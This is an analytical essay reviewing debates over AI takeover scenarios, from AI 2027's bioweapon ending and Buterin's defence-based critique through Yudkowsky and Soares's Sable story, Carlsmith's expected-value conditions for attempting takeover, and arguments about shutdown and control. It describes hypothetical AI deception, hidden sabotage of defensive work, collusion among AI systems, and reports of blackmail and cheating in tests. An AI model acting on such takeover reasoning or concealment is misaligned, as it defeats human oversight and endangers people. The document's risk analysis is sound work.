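Life is good for a while, with cures for cancer and even ageing by 2029, and factories and solar panels spread across the prairies and icecaps. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 decides that people are in the way. It releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities, which infect almost everyone without causing symptoms until it triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours. Drones kill the few survivors, such as sailors on submarines and people who had prepared bunkers, and robots scan the victims' brains for later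 study.

The killing takes up one paragraph, in which nobody manages to do anything about it.

### Buterin's objection

Vitalik Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) criticises that paragraph. Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, expects superhuman AI later than 2027, but he leaves aside both the timing and whether such AI would be dangerous by default. He objects that the leading AI's powers grow until they are almost godlike, while everyone else's economic and defensive powers stay roughly the same. He thinks this is inconsistent with a world where ageing has been cured and nanobots are an emerging technology. If the strongest AI can turn fields into factories by 2030, he argues, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters.

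He begins with defences that people are already developing. Better ventilation, filters and ultraviolet light might cut the transmission of airborne disease to a quarter. Passive tests that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, might cut it to a third. Even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways might divide it by another 1.5. Multiplying the three gives

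$$4 \times 3 \times 1.5 = 18$$

which is within the range he offers, "perhaps 10-20x". The quantity he is dividing is the basic reproduction number, the average number of people that one case infects when nobody is immune. If it falls below 1, an outbreak dies out. For measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, the usual estimates are 12 to 18, and dividing those by 18 gives 0.67 to 1. Buterin concludes that no airborne disease in existence could keep spreading. At the bottom of his range this isn't quite right, because measles divided by 10 still infects between 1.2 and 1.8 people per case.

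The multiplication also assumes that each defence removes the same share of whatever the others leave. Suppose the filters stop three-quarters of all infections, mostly in offices and trains, and the remaining quarter happen inside households. A test that sends an infected woman home to her family will do little to prevent those infections. The figures are rough guesses, and a weapon an AI system designed to get past the filters could be much harder to stop than measles. To detect a weapon that spreads silently, Buterin relies on machines that continuously sequence genetic material in the environment and flag anything new.

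In the scenario, ageing is cured in early 2029, and he finds it implausible that by mid-2030 nobody in that world would have a wearable device that prints and injects protection against any infection. He admits that the biological defences he describes wouldn't stop mosquito-sized killer drones or mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image versions of the usual molecules). But he thinks that neither could produce such a sudden, clean victory, and that it is easier to see how people would defend against them.

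Buterin expects a biological war with an AI system to be extremely dangerous whatever we do, and he doesn't predict that humans would win. He hopes that a high chance of even partial failure would deter an AI system that already had a comfortable position in the world. That would work only if the survivors of a failed attack could do the AI some harm.

All these defences have three preconditions, which he states himself:

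- Local authorities, human or AI, run physical security, and they are not all puppets of Consensus-1.
- Consensus-1 can't hack everybody else's defences and disable them at once.
- Consensus-1 doesn't control the flow of information so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves.

He thinks the choices of the next few years will determine whether governments all come to depend on a single contractor for physical security or adopt local and open-source technology.

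By his own account, he is more optimistic about defending against hacking than most security experts. An attacker with the only superintelligent bug-finder would find plenty of bugs, but developers with comparable tools could find and fix them before releasing the software, leaving none for the attacker. Part of his evidence is a falling trend in bugs per thousand lines of code, but this evidence is thin because it comes from a survey he had an AI research tool compile. His argument from consistency is better. If a hundred million superintelligent copies working at 2,400 times human speed can't write secure code, then superintelligence is much less powerful than the scenario assumes.

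As for persuasion, he wants a less centralised internet and AI assistants that run on people's own devices and are loyal to their owners. He concedes that getting these to everyone in time would be very difficult. But if one election cycle decides everything, it may be enough for politicians, civil servants and some programmers to have them.

Whether these preconditions hold depends mostly on who controls what, and very little on virology. Buterin still favours the usual policies of slowing AI down and working on alignment, but the preconditions make him wary of any plan to build one dominant, well-behaved AI system, because nobody would be left to resist it if it turned out to be misaligned.

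### Kokotajlo's replies

Daniel Kokotajlo, AI 2027's lead author, reposted the essay on the discussion site LessWrong and answered it point by point in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025). He agreed that a rival company with a friendly superintelligence could foil any particular attack, including one with bioweapons, but he didn't think there would be such a company.

Kokotajlo imagines that by 2028 the leading companies and their AI systems are absorbing, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The medical advances of 2029 therefore come almost entirely from OpenBrain's and DeepCent's systems, which would not help people defend themselves. This explanation removes the contradiction that Buterin thought he had found. But Kokotajlo also wrote that, as far as he remembered, the scenario doesn't mention any of it, and he called it his "headcanon", a fan's word for things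 they believe about a story that aren't in the text. Buterin had pictured a world where the second-strongest AI system was on people's side, and nothing he had read ruled that out.

Kokotajlo also denied that the defenders could trust their own AI systems. In the race ending, nobody works out in time how to make AI systems loyal to anyone, so a minister's AI assistant is either too weak to protect her from manipulation or misaligned itself. DeepCent raced as hard as OpenBrain, so its systems are no more trustworthy, and American leaders wouldn't trust a Chinese assistant anyway. A friendly system six months behind the leading one would probably lose. He would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier, but he expects making an AI system trustworthy to set a company back by more than that.

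A well-defended country would still have to win the war. France, for example, might protect its power grid from hackers and then face an army of robots built in the United States and China.

He partly conceded the criticism of the final attack. He suspected that real events would be much messier than in the text, perhaps a war instead of a single strike, and explained that he and his co-authors had been under pressure to keep the scenario simple and short. He still thought humanity's position would be grim once the government and the company trusted a deceptive superintelligence. He also invited Buterin to write a rival scenario.

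The most useful part of the discussion is about whether anyone at OpenBrain would notice an AI system avoiding work on defences. Tom Davidson, a researcher who joined the thread, doubted that the system could hide this. The staff could ask it for the fifty most promising defensive projects and ask human experts for fifty of their own. A good idea missing from the AI's list would then be a warning sign. Kokotajlo answered with a comparison to OpenAI. Many people worry about that company gathering too much power, and outside experts could list ten reforms that would prevent it. The company may well be pursuing none of them, yet there is no consensus that this proves bad intentions.

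Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, thought this was the wrong comparison. He said OpenBrain's power over its own AI was closer to the power that the US government and all of civil society would have over OpenAI if they acted together. Kokotajlo agreed that the situation would be different if the company were united and suspicious. He had been imagining leaders who trusted Agent-5 and a few junior employees who didn't.

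By this point the argument was about what one company's management would believe in 2028. That is a very specific social detail, and nobody in the thread had much evidence on it.

Davidson also asked why several misaligned AI systems would side with one another rather than with people. Any one of them could inform on the rest for a reward, and people have courts and contracts to make their promises credible. Finnveden doubted that people would offer enough, even if an offer would save them.

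If defensive AI always keeps ahead of harmful AI, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky asked, where is the AI that talks people out of the delusions that chatbots have encouraged, and why did nobody build it first? He added that even Covid-19 didn't get governments to shut down gain-of-function research, in which scientists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. Buterin had shown at most that a society with advanced AI could defend itself, and he had conceded that deploying many of his defences quickly may be unrealistic in today's world.

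Short scenarios also tend to leave out the suppliers an AI system would depend on. A new weapon needs raw materials, precision manufacturing and repeated tests. The F-35 fighter, for example, took about fifteen years to go from first design to large-scale production. An AI system that hires people needs money, and governments can freeze bank accounts. But a very capable system might need far fewer experiments than human engineers do, and only one of its many possible weapons has to work. The problem is smaller in AI 2027, where people let the AI systems build their own industrial economy before the attack.

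### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor reject the story long before it reaches 2030. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the two Princeton computer scientists argue that the effects of AI will take decades to arrive, as those of earlier general-purpose technologies did. They offer this as the median outcome, not a certainty. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The word caused enough confusion that they wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title.

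They expect delay because a new capability has little effect until somebody turns it into a product, organisations change how they work, and regulators allow it. This takes longest where mistakes have serious consequences. They had compiled about fifty cases in which organisations use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to reoffend or to mistreat a child. Most used decades-old statistical techniques. Hospitals did try a newer tool, from the software company Epic, to predict sepsis. It had done well in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Self-driving cars took more than two decades because developers had to show that each round of driving was safe before attempting a larger one.

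On this view, the first sentence of the payments story is the least believable, because a government that takes years to approve a sepsis alarm wouldn't give one AI system control of its electricity and money.

For the risks that remain, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend *resilience*, which they define as the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, they compare it with attempts to keep powerful AI out of the wrong hands. Such attempts depend on a single chokepoint and fail when it does, whereas resilience spreads the defences across society. Their favourite precedent is computer security. When worms began to spread across the internet, companies paid people to report flaws, tested software automatically and got better at patching it. Nobody restricted access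 to computers. Automated tools have been better than humans at finding flaws for years, and although anyone could download them, they have been used mainly for defence.

The same essay contains two admissions that weaken the case against takeover scenarios. One is that slow adoption limits the effects on jobs and the economy but doesn't protect anyone from misuse, because an attacker needn't wait for organisations to change how they work. Kapoor and Narayanan mean human attackers, but an AI system that already had the access it needed wouldn't have to wait either. Slow adoption therefore helps mainly by keeping such a system from getting that access.

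The other is that governments are bad at resilience. It requires legislation, funding and cooperation between agencies. The US federal government isn't known for its competence at these, and they call the policy response so far underwhelming. In slides that share the original essay's title, Narayanan had been more optimistic about preparation for catastrophic risks: "We have work to do but we're on track." Yudkowsky's question about defences that nobody built applies to this programme as much as to Buterin's.

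The 2026 essay replied to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson had called the original one of the best pieces of writing he had seen about AI and agreed that the economic evidence fits it. Then he asked, "But what if it's wrong?"

### The AI Futures Project's answer

The AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, thinks Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the most cautious adopters, when the boldest ones determine how quickly AI is adopted. While hospitals were failing to get a sepsis tool to work, doctors started using chatbots on their own. The group cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT in clinical decisions. It also cites surveys in which lawyers' use of AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year and 51% of government employees used it at least several times a week.

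These figures count any use at all, and asking a chatbot to check a treatment plan gives it much less authority than letting it run the ward. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about an earlier survey, in which 40% of American adults used generative AI but its use took up only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The AI Futures Project replies that hours are a poor measure of importance, since an official could use a chatbot to produce a national tariff policy in one sitting.

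Its stronger point is that the plot of AI 2027 needs only the AI companies, the government and the military to adopt AI quickly. The companies face little regulation and already use their own latest models. Hospitals and courts could take another thirty years to adopt AI without changing the ending. So a critic who argues from slow adoption has to show that those three would be slow, and evidence about sepsis alarms doesn't show that. The group's evidence about the military is weak as well. It points to $800 million of Defense Department contracts with four AI companies, but buying a system takes less trust than giving it control of an army.

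The two sides also disagree about defence. Narayanan and Kapoor favour auditing and monitoring AI systems and protecting the places attackers target, as spam filters do for fraudulent email. The AI Futures Project accepts this for AI at around human level, but thinks it would not be enough against much more capable AI. It cites an old computer security joke that a good password will protect you from ordinary criminals but not from Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service. Intelligence agencies face opponents like that, so they worry about the loyalty of their staff as well as the security of their computers. The group likewise wants AI systems that have no wish to attack us.

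Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk because further research might show that the true risk is zero. The AI Futures Project takes this as advice to ignore the risk, although Narayanan and Kapoor don't explicitly recommend that. It responds with the example of Covid-19 in the first days of March 2020, when some people extrapolated from the spread of the coronavirus in Wuhan and expected a pandemic, while others thought that this required too many unproven assumptions. This is nearly the reverse of Nordmann's complaint, because the doubters were still questioning the "if" when the "then" happened. Covid-19 is a convenient example because the pandemic did occur. The group also mentions the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded, and replies that it is asking only for ordinary judgement under uncertainty.

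The AI Futures Project considers most of this secondary. It expects that AI systems will be improving themselves within two to ten years, and that this will make calculations about what AI can't do irrelevant. A superintelligent system could, for instance, persuade bureaucracies to cut their own red tape. If that is right, a fuller account of the regulators would change how the scenario unfolds but not its outcome.

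## The view that the verdict does not rest on the details

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think that any particular story about the future will get most of its details wrong, but that this hardly matters because nearly all the stories end the same way. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has long warned about advanced AI and whose president is Soares. Their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), relies on this *convergence claim* to argue that we can predict the ending without knowing the path. If they are right, a scenario can leave out regulators, courts and rival companies and still be credible.

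### The story of Sable

The first part of the book argues that AI systems trained by anything like present methods will have preferences very different from ours, and that once they are more powerful than us, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The second part is a story about an AI system called Sable. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* recounts how Sable engineers a virus that gives people cancer, and how people come to depend on AI for cures.

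Yudkowsky and Soares use the virus story to illustrate how their abstract arguments fit together, not to predict what will happen, and they rest their case on those arguments. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they explain that they chose the plot because it was plausible and easy to write. They can't predict the order of future breakthroughs any more than they can predict the weather a month from now, and each detail they add is another chance to be wrong, since two claims together are never more probable than either alone. They would have preferred to write ten stories, or a hundred, because "when almost all pathways have the same endpoint, that endpoint is predictable".

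They sketch three other ways the story could begin. Researchers might find a breakthrough in long-term memory or in learning from less data. Progress might stall for years until someone's tinkering pays off. Or there might be no breakthrough, and AI might spread slowly through the economy while people patch each problem as it comes up. Then, on an ordinary day, the world passes the point where AI systems acting together could cut humans out.

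Yudkowsky and Soares also invite unpersuaded readers to write their own story in similar detail, and expect that an optimistic one will make the AI either too easy to align or too weak. This makes their book much harder to attack in the way Buterin attacked AI 2027. If a critic shows that air filters would stop the virus, they can drop the virus without changing how the story ends.

Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, objected that the book's scenarios are very improbable because they require a string of unlikely steps. The AI would have to build biological weapons, blackmail everyone in its way and escape the notice of the authorities. The blogger TheZvi replied in *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that the AI, Sable, doesn't need every step to work, because it tries different things and keeps backup plans.

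Both could be right about the arithmetic. Suppose an AI system has five independent plans, each with a 30% chance of working. If it needs all five, it succeeds about once in 400 attempts. If any one is enough and failures cost it nothing, its chance is

$$1 - 0.7^5 \approx 0.83$$

But if people notice the first failure and shut the system down, it gets only one try, with a 30% chance of success. TheZvi doesn't believe that anyone would turn off the server farms at the first sign of trouble, and the reply to Marcus depends on this belief about society.

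### Adding up the paths

The convergence claim is about a sum like the one for the payments story, with whole paths, the *H*s, in place of the ways of filling in a single text:

$$P(E) = \sum_i P(H_i)\,P(E \mid H_i)$$

Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they don't know the first factor, the probability of each path, but they claim that the second factor is high for almost every path.

Suppose their three alternative openings are the only possible paths. In this invented example, the paths have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and each has a 0.9 probability of ending badly.

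$$0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.9$$

Changing the probabilities of the paths makes no difference, because they always add up to 1. Someone who wrongly expected the stall to be the most likely path would still get 0.9. This is a strength of the claim, and it explains how a person can be vague about the next ten years but confident about the outcome.

Now suppose that the 0.9 on each path takes for granted that society stays passive, and that there is a 0.4 chance of a response effective enough to avert the disaster whichever path we are on. The figure falls to

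$$0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$$

Writing more stories won't reveal this if they all share the assumption. A hundred stories about a passive society would still give 0.9, when the right answer would be 0.54. The answer also depends heavily on whether a response would work on one path or on all of them. If it could work only on the slow path, where people have years to notice what is happening, the answer would be about 0.83 instead of 0.54.

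Counting stories can also mislead because the stories may not be equally likely. If 99 stories out of 100 end in ruin, but the hundredth has half the probability, the chance of ruin is at most about 50%. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith credits Ben Garfinkel with the comparison that most arrangements of car parts don't make a working car, but that is no reason to think a particular car won't start, because somebody chose how to arrange its parts. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that nobody knows how to choose an AI system's goals that precisely. Carlsmith regards this as an open empirical question.

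### Everything that has to go right

Soares had made a related argument three years earlier in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022). "Disjunctive" means that any one of many failures is enough to cause ruin. Soares thought that survival required an unlikely course of events, and he put the probability of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%. He was responding to people who kept telling him that he seemed to expect such a course of events to lead to catastrophe.

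He listed what has to go right. The world needs a workable plan for using advanced AI safely, a leading organisation that accepts the plan and has time to carry it out, and governments that don't interfere. Researchers need to foresee every lethal technical problem early enough to solve it. Inside the organisation, managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones under immense pressure, and staff must neither leak the technology nor leave to start a rival.

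Much of this is social detail, although none of it is a story. Soares makes general claims about how well institutions perform instead of describing particular ones.

Suppose survival required only three conditions, each with a 50% chance of being met. The chance of survival would be one in eight if the conditions were independent, and one in two if they always held or failed together. Soares accepts that his conditions are correlated, mainly through humanity's general competence, and that survival is therefore more likely than the product suggests. He also accepts that listing more problems can't push the probability of survival below the probability that he is wrong about that competence. The one thing he says would defeat his whole argument is humanity rapidly becoming much more competent about AI than it seems to be about everything else.

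His figure of more than 90% therefore requires the chance of such a change to be below 10%. His main evidence is the Covid-19 pandemic, when the US federal government banned private testing, confiscated protective equipment that states had bought, and warned citizens against using it. He thinks a world that responded like that to a pandemic would also waste a warning from AI. He also suspects that each optimist trusts the part of the problem they know least. Technical people can see that the technical work is going badly and assume that policymakers are handling the problem, while policymakers assume that technical people are.

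That last observation seems realistic, but the pandemic evidence is mixed, since governments also closed schools and businesses within weeks, at enormous cost. It seems like weak evidence for putting the chance of an unusually competent response below one in ten, and the verdict depends on that number.

### When takeover is easy

A commenter called titotal noticed that Soares's list left out the premise that an early rogue AI would defeat us, which Soares seemed to treat as nearly certain. Rob Bensinger, who had helped edit the post, defended the premise by arguing that human intelligence is a poor standard. Evolution never selected our brains for science, and most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads. AlphaGo Zero, an AI system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself for about 72 hours, surpassed what people had worked out in some 2,500 years.

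MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) also makes a disjunctive argument. An AI system could have many separate advantages over human scientists and engineers, such as speed or mathematical ability, and any one might be enough for it to outperform them quickly.

Bensinger called the Go result a strong hint but not a proof. Go has complete rules, so the program could practise on any number of simulated games. An AI system planning to overthrow a government has no comparable simulator, and a failed rehearsal might get it caught.

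Carlsmith, who had published a step-by-step estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI in 2022, later worked out how much depends on this premise. He argues that attempting takeover is rational for an AI system only if several conditions hold. The system must be able to plan and act on its plans, and takeover must be among the plans it considers. It must also care about outcomes in the world over a long enough period. An AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee, for example, gains nothing from conquering the world if conquest takes a year. Finally, its incentives must favour takeover over everything else it could do.

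A simplified version of that last condition fits on one line. Let *p* be the system's chance of success if it tries. Let *S* be the value it places on succeeding, *F* the value it places on failing, and *B* the value of its best option that leaves people in charge. It tries if

$$pS + (1 - p)F > B$$

Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the system, a failed one 0, and peaceful cooperation 60. The system will attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 60%. If takeover is so easy that the chance is 99%, the system will attempt it even when success is worth only 61, because failure is so unlikely.

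Carlsmith finds that the classic arguments, in Yudkowsky's writing and in Nick Bostrom's 2014 work, rely very heavily on the easy case, in which AI systems could take over by a very wide variety of methods with a very high probability of success. He agrees that the situation is extremely scary if such systems arrive. The convergence claim depends on the same assumption. When *p* is close to 1 whatever anyone does, the police, the courts and rival companies can't change the ending, so an author loses little by leaving them out.

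When *p* is lower, the details matter to the calculation again. The chance of success depends on who guards the data centres and who reads the logs. The value of failure depends on what people do to a system they catch, and the value of cooperation depends on what they offer it.

The number of routes matters too. If an AI system has twenty routes to power and people have an independent 90% chance of blocking each one, the chance that they block all twenty is only 12%. With two routes, it is 81%. Real routes aren't independent, since cutting electricity to the data centres might close a dozen at once. Carlsmith makes a similar point about the AI's own inhibitions. If its developers have given it an aversion to lying, it will probably find a route that involves no lies if there are many routes, but perhaps not if there are few.

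He grants that the extremely powerful systems may be the ones we ultimately have to worry about. But weaker systems will come first, and people could use them to improve computer security, alignment research and perhaps international coordination. Society would then be better defended than it is now when the powerful systems arrive, though how much better depends on what people do in the meantime.

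### Who would switch it off?

*Takeover Not Required*, an essay MIRI published as its author's personal view, tries to show that an AI system wouldn't need to defeat anybody because people would give it control. It argues that the most dangerous system will almost by definition be the most capable one, and that companies connect the most capable system to everything they can because it makes money.

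The author describes two investment firms with equally good trading systems. One has a team check every recommendation before acting on it, while the other follows them all without checking. Once the systems reliably beat human traders, the careless firm makes far more money because it can place hundreds or thousands more trades a day, so firms that insist on understanding their AI lose to their competitors.

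People usually reply that we could always shut the system down. The author calls this a "fabricated option", something physically possible that nobody has reason to expect. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off all electric power for two minutes as a tribute. Critics warned of lost production and danger to life, and the plan was reduced to a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. Shutting down AI would cause much greater losses, and people would first have to agree that the threat was real. The essay puts the deaths at up to 90 in the New York blackout of 2003 and about 700 in the Texas power failure of 2021, so it would be hard to persuade even a friendly audience to accept a deliberate blackout.

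Giving up AI also gets harder every year. If AI lets a hospital save 200 patients a week instead of 100, returning to its old methods would mean letting 100 more people die each week. Nobody has built an off switch, so it isn't clear what would happen if the US president ordered every AI company to shut down tomorrow.

Critics of takeover scenarios ask why nobody steps in. *Takeover Not Required* reverses the demand and asks the critics which institution would step in, on whose authority, and how it would win agreement in time. A critic who writes "the government would cut the power" in the margin of the payments story has added a social detail without evidence, just like an author who writes "the public barely reacted". This demand on critics seems fair. Gruetzemacher's shutdown mechanism, which only humans can operate, is the right kind of answer, provided that somebody installs it beforehand.

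But the essay consists almost entirely of social details, so it doesn't support the view that they are irrelevant. In the example with three paths, its argument concerns the 0.4 chance of an effective response. A reader it persuades might lower that chance to 0.1, which would raise the probability of disaster from 0.54 to 0.81. Narayanan and Kapoor would dispute the first step, since they expect organisations to hand over important decisions slowly. The Edison story is also weak evidence about emergencies, as the author half concedes, because honouring an inventor is a weaker motive than staying alive.

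### The charge that nobody can test it

Yudkowsky and Soares rest their case on the abstract arguments, so a critic has to challenge those. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) do this at length in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They founded the AI company Mechanize, and they begin by saying that their critics think their work will destroy the world.

They complain that the book offers stories instead of evidence. The chapter that argues for misalignment contains an 800-word dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 words about an invented company, but practically no research on real AI systems. They ask for a theory that also predicts something about the systems people already use, not for proof that a hostile superintelligence exists.

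Yudkowsky and Soares reply in advance that a chatbot's friendliness shows little about its goals, because its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues think that this reasoning would make anyone suspicious of anything. A colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office might be planning to poison everybody, but it would be silly to suspect this without some specific sign.

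We can write the dispute in terms of odds. Let *T* be the theory that AI systems have goals that would prove lethal once they were powerful, *R* the rival theory that they don't, and *D* the fact that present systems mostly behave well. Then

$$\frac{P(T \mid D)}{P(R \mid D)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(R)} \times \frac{P(D \mid T)}{P(D \mid R)}$$

If both theories predict good behaviour from weak systems, the last fraction is 1, and the good behaviour does not change the odds. Barnett and colleagues think that *T* most naturally predicts that we would have caught AI systems plotting by now, and that its defenders reinterpreted it afterwards. If the defenders are right about what *T* predicts, the good behaviour neither refutes nor supports it, so their confidence in *T* has to come from something else.

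The supplement does list incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, such as blackmail in tests and cheating on coding tasks. Barnett and colleagues answer that these are human vices, not signs of an alien mind. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of the essay thought this missed the danger, since a superintelligent human with selfish preferences could be disastrous too. Another argued that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable, and that a logical argument can be good evidence before then. That is reasonable, but the argument here is good evidence only if its premises are true, and one of them is that takeover would be easy.

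Barnett and colleagues also attack that premise. Yudkowsky and Soares divide history into a time before AI can kill us and a time after, and argue that safety measures tested in the first period have to work on the first try in the second. Barnett and colleagues expect a long stretch in between. They point out that Microsoft is too powerful for anyone simply to switch off but couldn't conquer the world. They expect AI systems to pass through a similar stage, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people see problems and correct them. They cite the improvement from GPT-1 to GPT-5, which came from repeated patching.

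Bensinger answered the broad argument from gradual progress by comparing it to a ruler's claim that his general can never stage a coup because the general receives only one new soldier a day. The army grows smoothly, but on some day it becomes large enough for a coup, and tests of the general's loyalty before that day won't reliably show what he will do after it.

The comparison does show that slow growth can't remove the threshold, but it also shows how much the threshold depends on other people. Whether a general can seize power with 5,000 men depends on whether the men would follow him and on who else has an army. A ruler with years of warning can do something about both.

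### MacAskill's smaller measures

The philosopher William MacAskill shares many of these objections, although he takes the risk of AI takeover seriously. In his review of the book, he called the fiction and the parables a distraction and criticised the comparison between AI training and evolution. His main disagreement is about the period when AI systems are roughly as capable as people. He expects humans to align one system, then use it to help align a slightly more capable one, and so on up to superintelligence.

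Clara Collier, who reviewed the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, made a related criticism in a comment on *Contra Collier on IABIED*, a response to her review. She argued that the book's scenario makes sense only if there is a radical break between the first dangerous AI system and earlier ones. TheZvi denies this, and the supplement's slow opening is meant to work without such a break. Bensinger thinks gradual progress improves our chances only as much as driving off a 200-foot cliff instead of a 2,000-foot one would. He expects AI assistants weak enough to be safe to be too weak to solve the problem.

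MacAskill also suggested that a misaligned AI might be risk-averse and settle for a wage instead of gambling on takeover. In Carlsmith's terms, such a system cares a great deal about avoiding *F*. Its risk aversion protects us only while failure is a real possibility. Bensinger added that leaving humans in charge carries risks for the AI, since they might build a less cautious rival. That lowers the value of *B* and could make taking control the safer choice.

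In the discussion under Bensinger's *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, MacAskill said he thinks the risk of takeover is high but not extremely high, and gave 1% to 40% as an example of such a view. He favours doing many things that each help a little, including some that slow AI down. He asked how anyone could be so confident that all this work, with extra time and help from AI systems, would not be enough. This is an objection to the convergence claim itself, because that claim has to hold even on the paths where people make this effort.

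A commenter asked in return how the small measures were supposed to add up. That depends on how much each one reduces the risk, which neither side has measured. If the risk starts at 90%, ten measures that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would lower it to about 31%, while ten that each remove a hundredth would lower it only to about 81%.

### One ending, several policies

Even if every path ended the same way, a government might still need to know which one it was on. Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that a measure that helps in one scenario can make another worse. Restricting the strongest models to the government and a few trusted parties might prevent misuse, but it would also help a small group to concentrate power. Someone who feared that more than misuse would want AI to be widely available and AI companies to disclose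 their own use of it.

Yudkowsky and Soares don't need to know which of their paths to catastrophe would come first, because their proposal would block all of them. Every path requires somebody to build a superintelligence, so they want governments to stop anyone from building one. Transformer's *Book Review* reports that their plan includes monitoring any cluster of more than eight top chips.

MacAskill considers such a ban extremely unlikely and warns that a badly designed one could do harm, because stopping the leading companies would let others catch up, leaving more competitors if the race resumed. Bensinger replied that calling a proposal unlikely can help to make it so, and that many ideas seem politically hopeless until suddenly they don't. But the question that *Takeover Not Required* puts to the optimists also applies to the ban's supporters, who have to say which institution would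 find a hidden cluster of nine chips and what it would do about a country that refused to admit inspectors.

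## The view that writing the institutions out is the test

*Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*, published by the AI Futures Project in October 2025, argues that every serious proposal should face practical questions like the one about hidden chips. Its test is to write a plausible scenario in which the proposal makes the world better. The group expects many proposals to fail this test.

A vague proposal or a vague fear can survive for years because nobody has had to decide who does what, and when. The payments story has one sentence about a government handing its money and its electricity to a single AI system. Most countries leave these to different organisations, so a writer who described the handover month by month would need a minister who wanted to combine them and a parliament that let him. She might conclude that the handover was less likely than she had thought, or she might notice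 that two systems from the same supplier would be just as dangerous without any minister having to combine them.

Kokotajlo gave a stranger example in an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, *forecasts vs. fiction (ft. daniel kokotajlo)*. In one war game his team played while preparing AI 2027, the players told their AI systems to invent a lie detector that worked. The American and Chinese leaders could then question each other's officials every day about cheating on a treaty, which made a treaty possible. But the president also used the machine to test the loyalty of his own people, and the game ended in a coup and a countercoup. The game gave the team a possibility they hadn't thought of, in which the same invention helps diplomacy and wrecks domestic politics, though it isn't evidence that anyone could build such a machine.

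### What the writing is meant to expose

*Scenario Scrutiny* names six weaknesses. An *applause light* is a proposal made up of values nobody objects to, such as a call for "democratic" AI development from someone who hasn't thought about who would vote on what. A *bad analogy* applies a lesson from a case that differs in a crucial way. For example, workers who lost their jobs to earlier machines often found new jobs, so governments might offer retraining again, but an AI system as capable as a person could do the new jobs too. People who want to "beat China" leave *consequences unexamined*. The essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do with a one-year lead. It could choose policies as different as sabotaging Chinese projects, selling China the technology, or enjoying the economic growth until China caught up.

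Optimistic assumptions often involve somebody who doesn't follow their own incentives for no stated reason, like a country that signs an AI safety agreement and never looks for a way around it. The group recommends asking whether the world in the story is in equilibrium, meaning that everyone is already doing what serves them best, given what the others are doing. A reader objected that this works badly for governments whose leaders act on ego or whim, and cited American tariffs. The group does allow for irrational behaviour if the writer gives a reason for it.

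The authors found an inconsistency in their own draft. They wanted the United States and China to agree to a pause before either had an AI system that could outdo the best human programmers, but neither country would be able to check on the other because much of the technology for doing so didn't exist. They added a crash programme to develop it, which also changed what they recommend that governments do now.

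The last weakness is *missing what's important*, and the example is a law that makes AI companies pay for the harm they cause. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is using a system called Agent-4 internally to make its research 50 times faster, without knowing whether Agent-4 is misaligned. DeepCent is two months behind. OpenBrain may lose control of Agent-4 if it carries on, but shutting it down would cripple OpenBrain's research and let DeepCent take the lead. If the law existed in this world, it might have prevented a few risky product launches in earlier years, but it's hard to see how it would change this decision, because executives who are afraid of losing the race or losing control would worry little about a lawsuit.

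A supporter of liability could reply that she is mainly worried about criminals who misuse AI. In that case the courts and the company would both survive the harm, and the law could make the company pay. She could also say that liability is one of many measures she wants. The AI Futures Project accepts both replies. For a modest policy, it suggests finding a scenario in which the policy matters and then asking how much you had to change your original expectations to reach it. It criticizes people who expect a race and misaligned AI and recommend liability anyway.

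She could also write the law into an earlier chapter. Suppose Congress passes it in 2026 and OpenBrain's insurer refuses to cover any use of an untested system, even inside the company. OpenBrain then needs outside testers before it can switch Agent-4 on. The obvious problem with this version is that DeepCent has no such insurer. But two people can argue usefully about the insurer, which they probably couldn't have done about "liability".

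Passing the test doesn't make a policy good. The group compares a scenario to the blueprint a building firm submits with its bid. A client wouldn't award a contract just because a firm has a blueprint, but it's reasonable to turn away firms without one. The method differs from the usual government exercise. GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, for example, leaves out British policy so that officials can test policies against several futures.

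### The group takes its own test

The AI Futures Project promised to write a scenario for its own recommendations, and published *AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", in July 2026. In the story, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before AI systems would have taken over AI research completely. They delay superintelligence until 2040, make all AI research public, and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. If the deal breaks down, the plan is to destroy the data centres built since it began, so that nobody can race faster than they could have before the deal.

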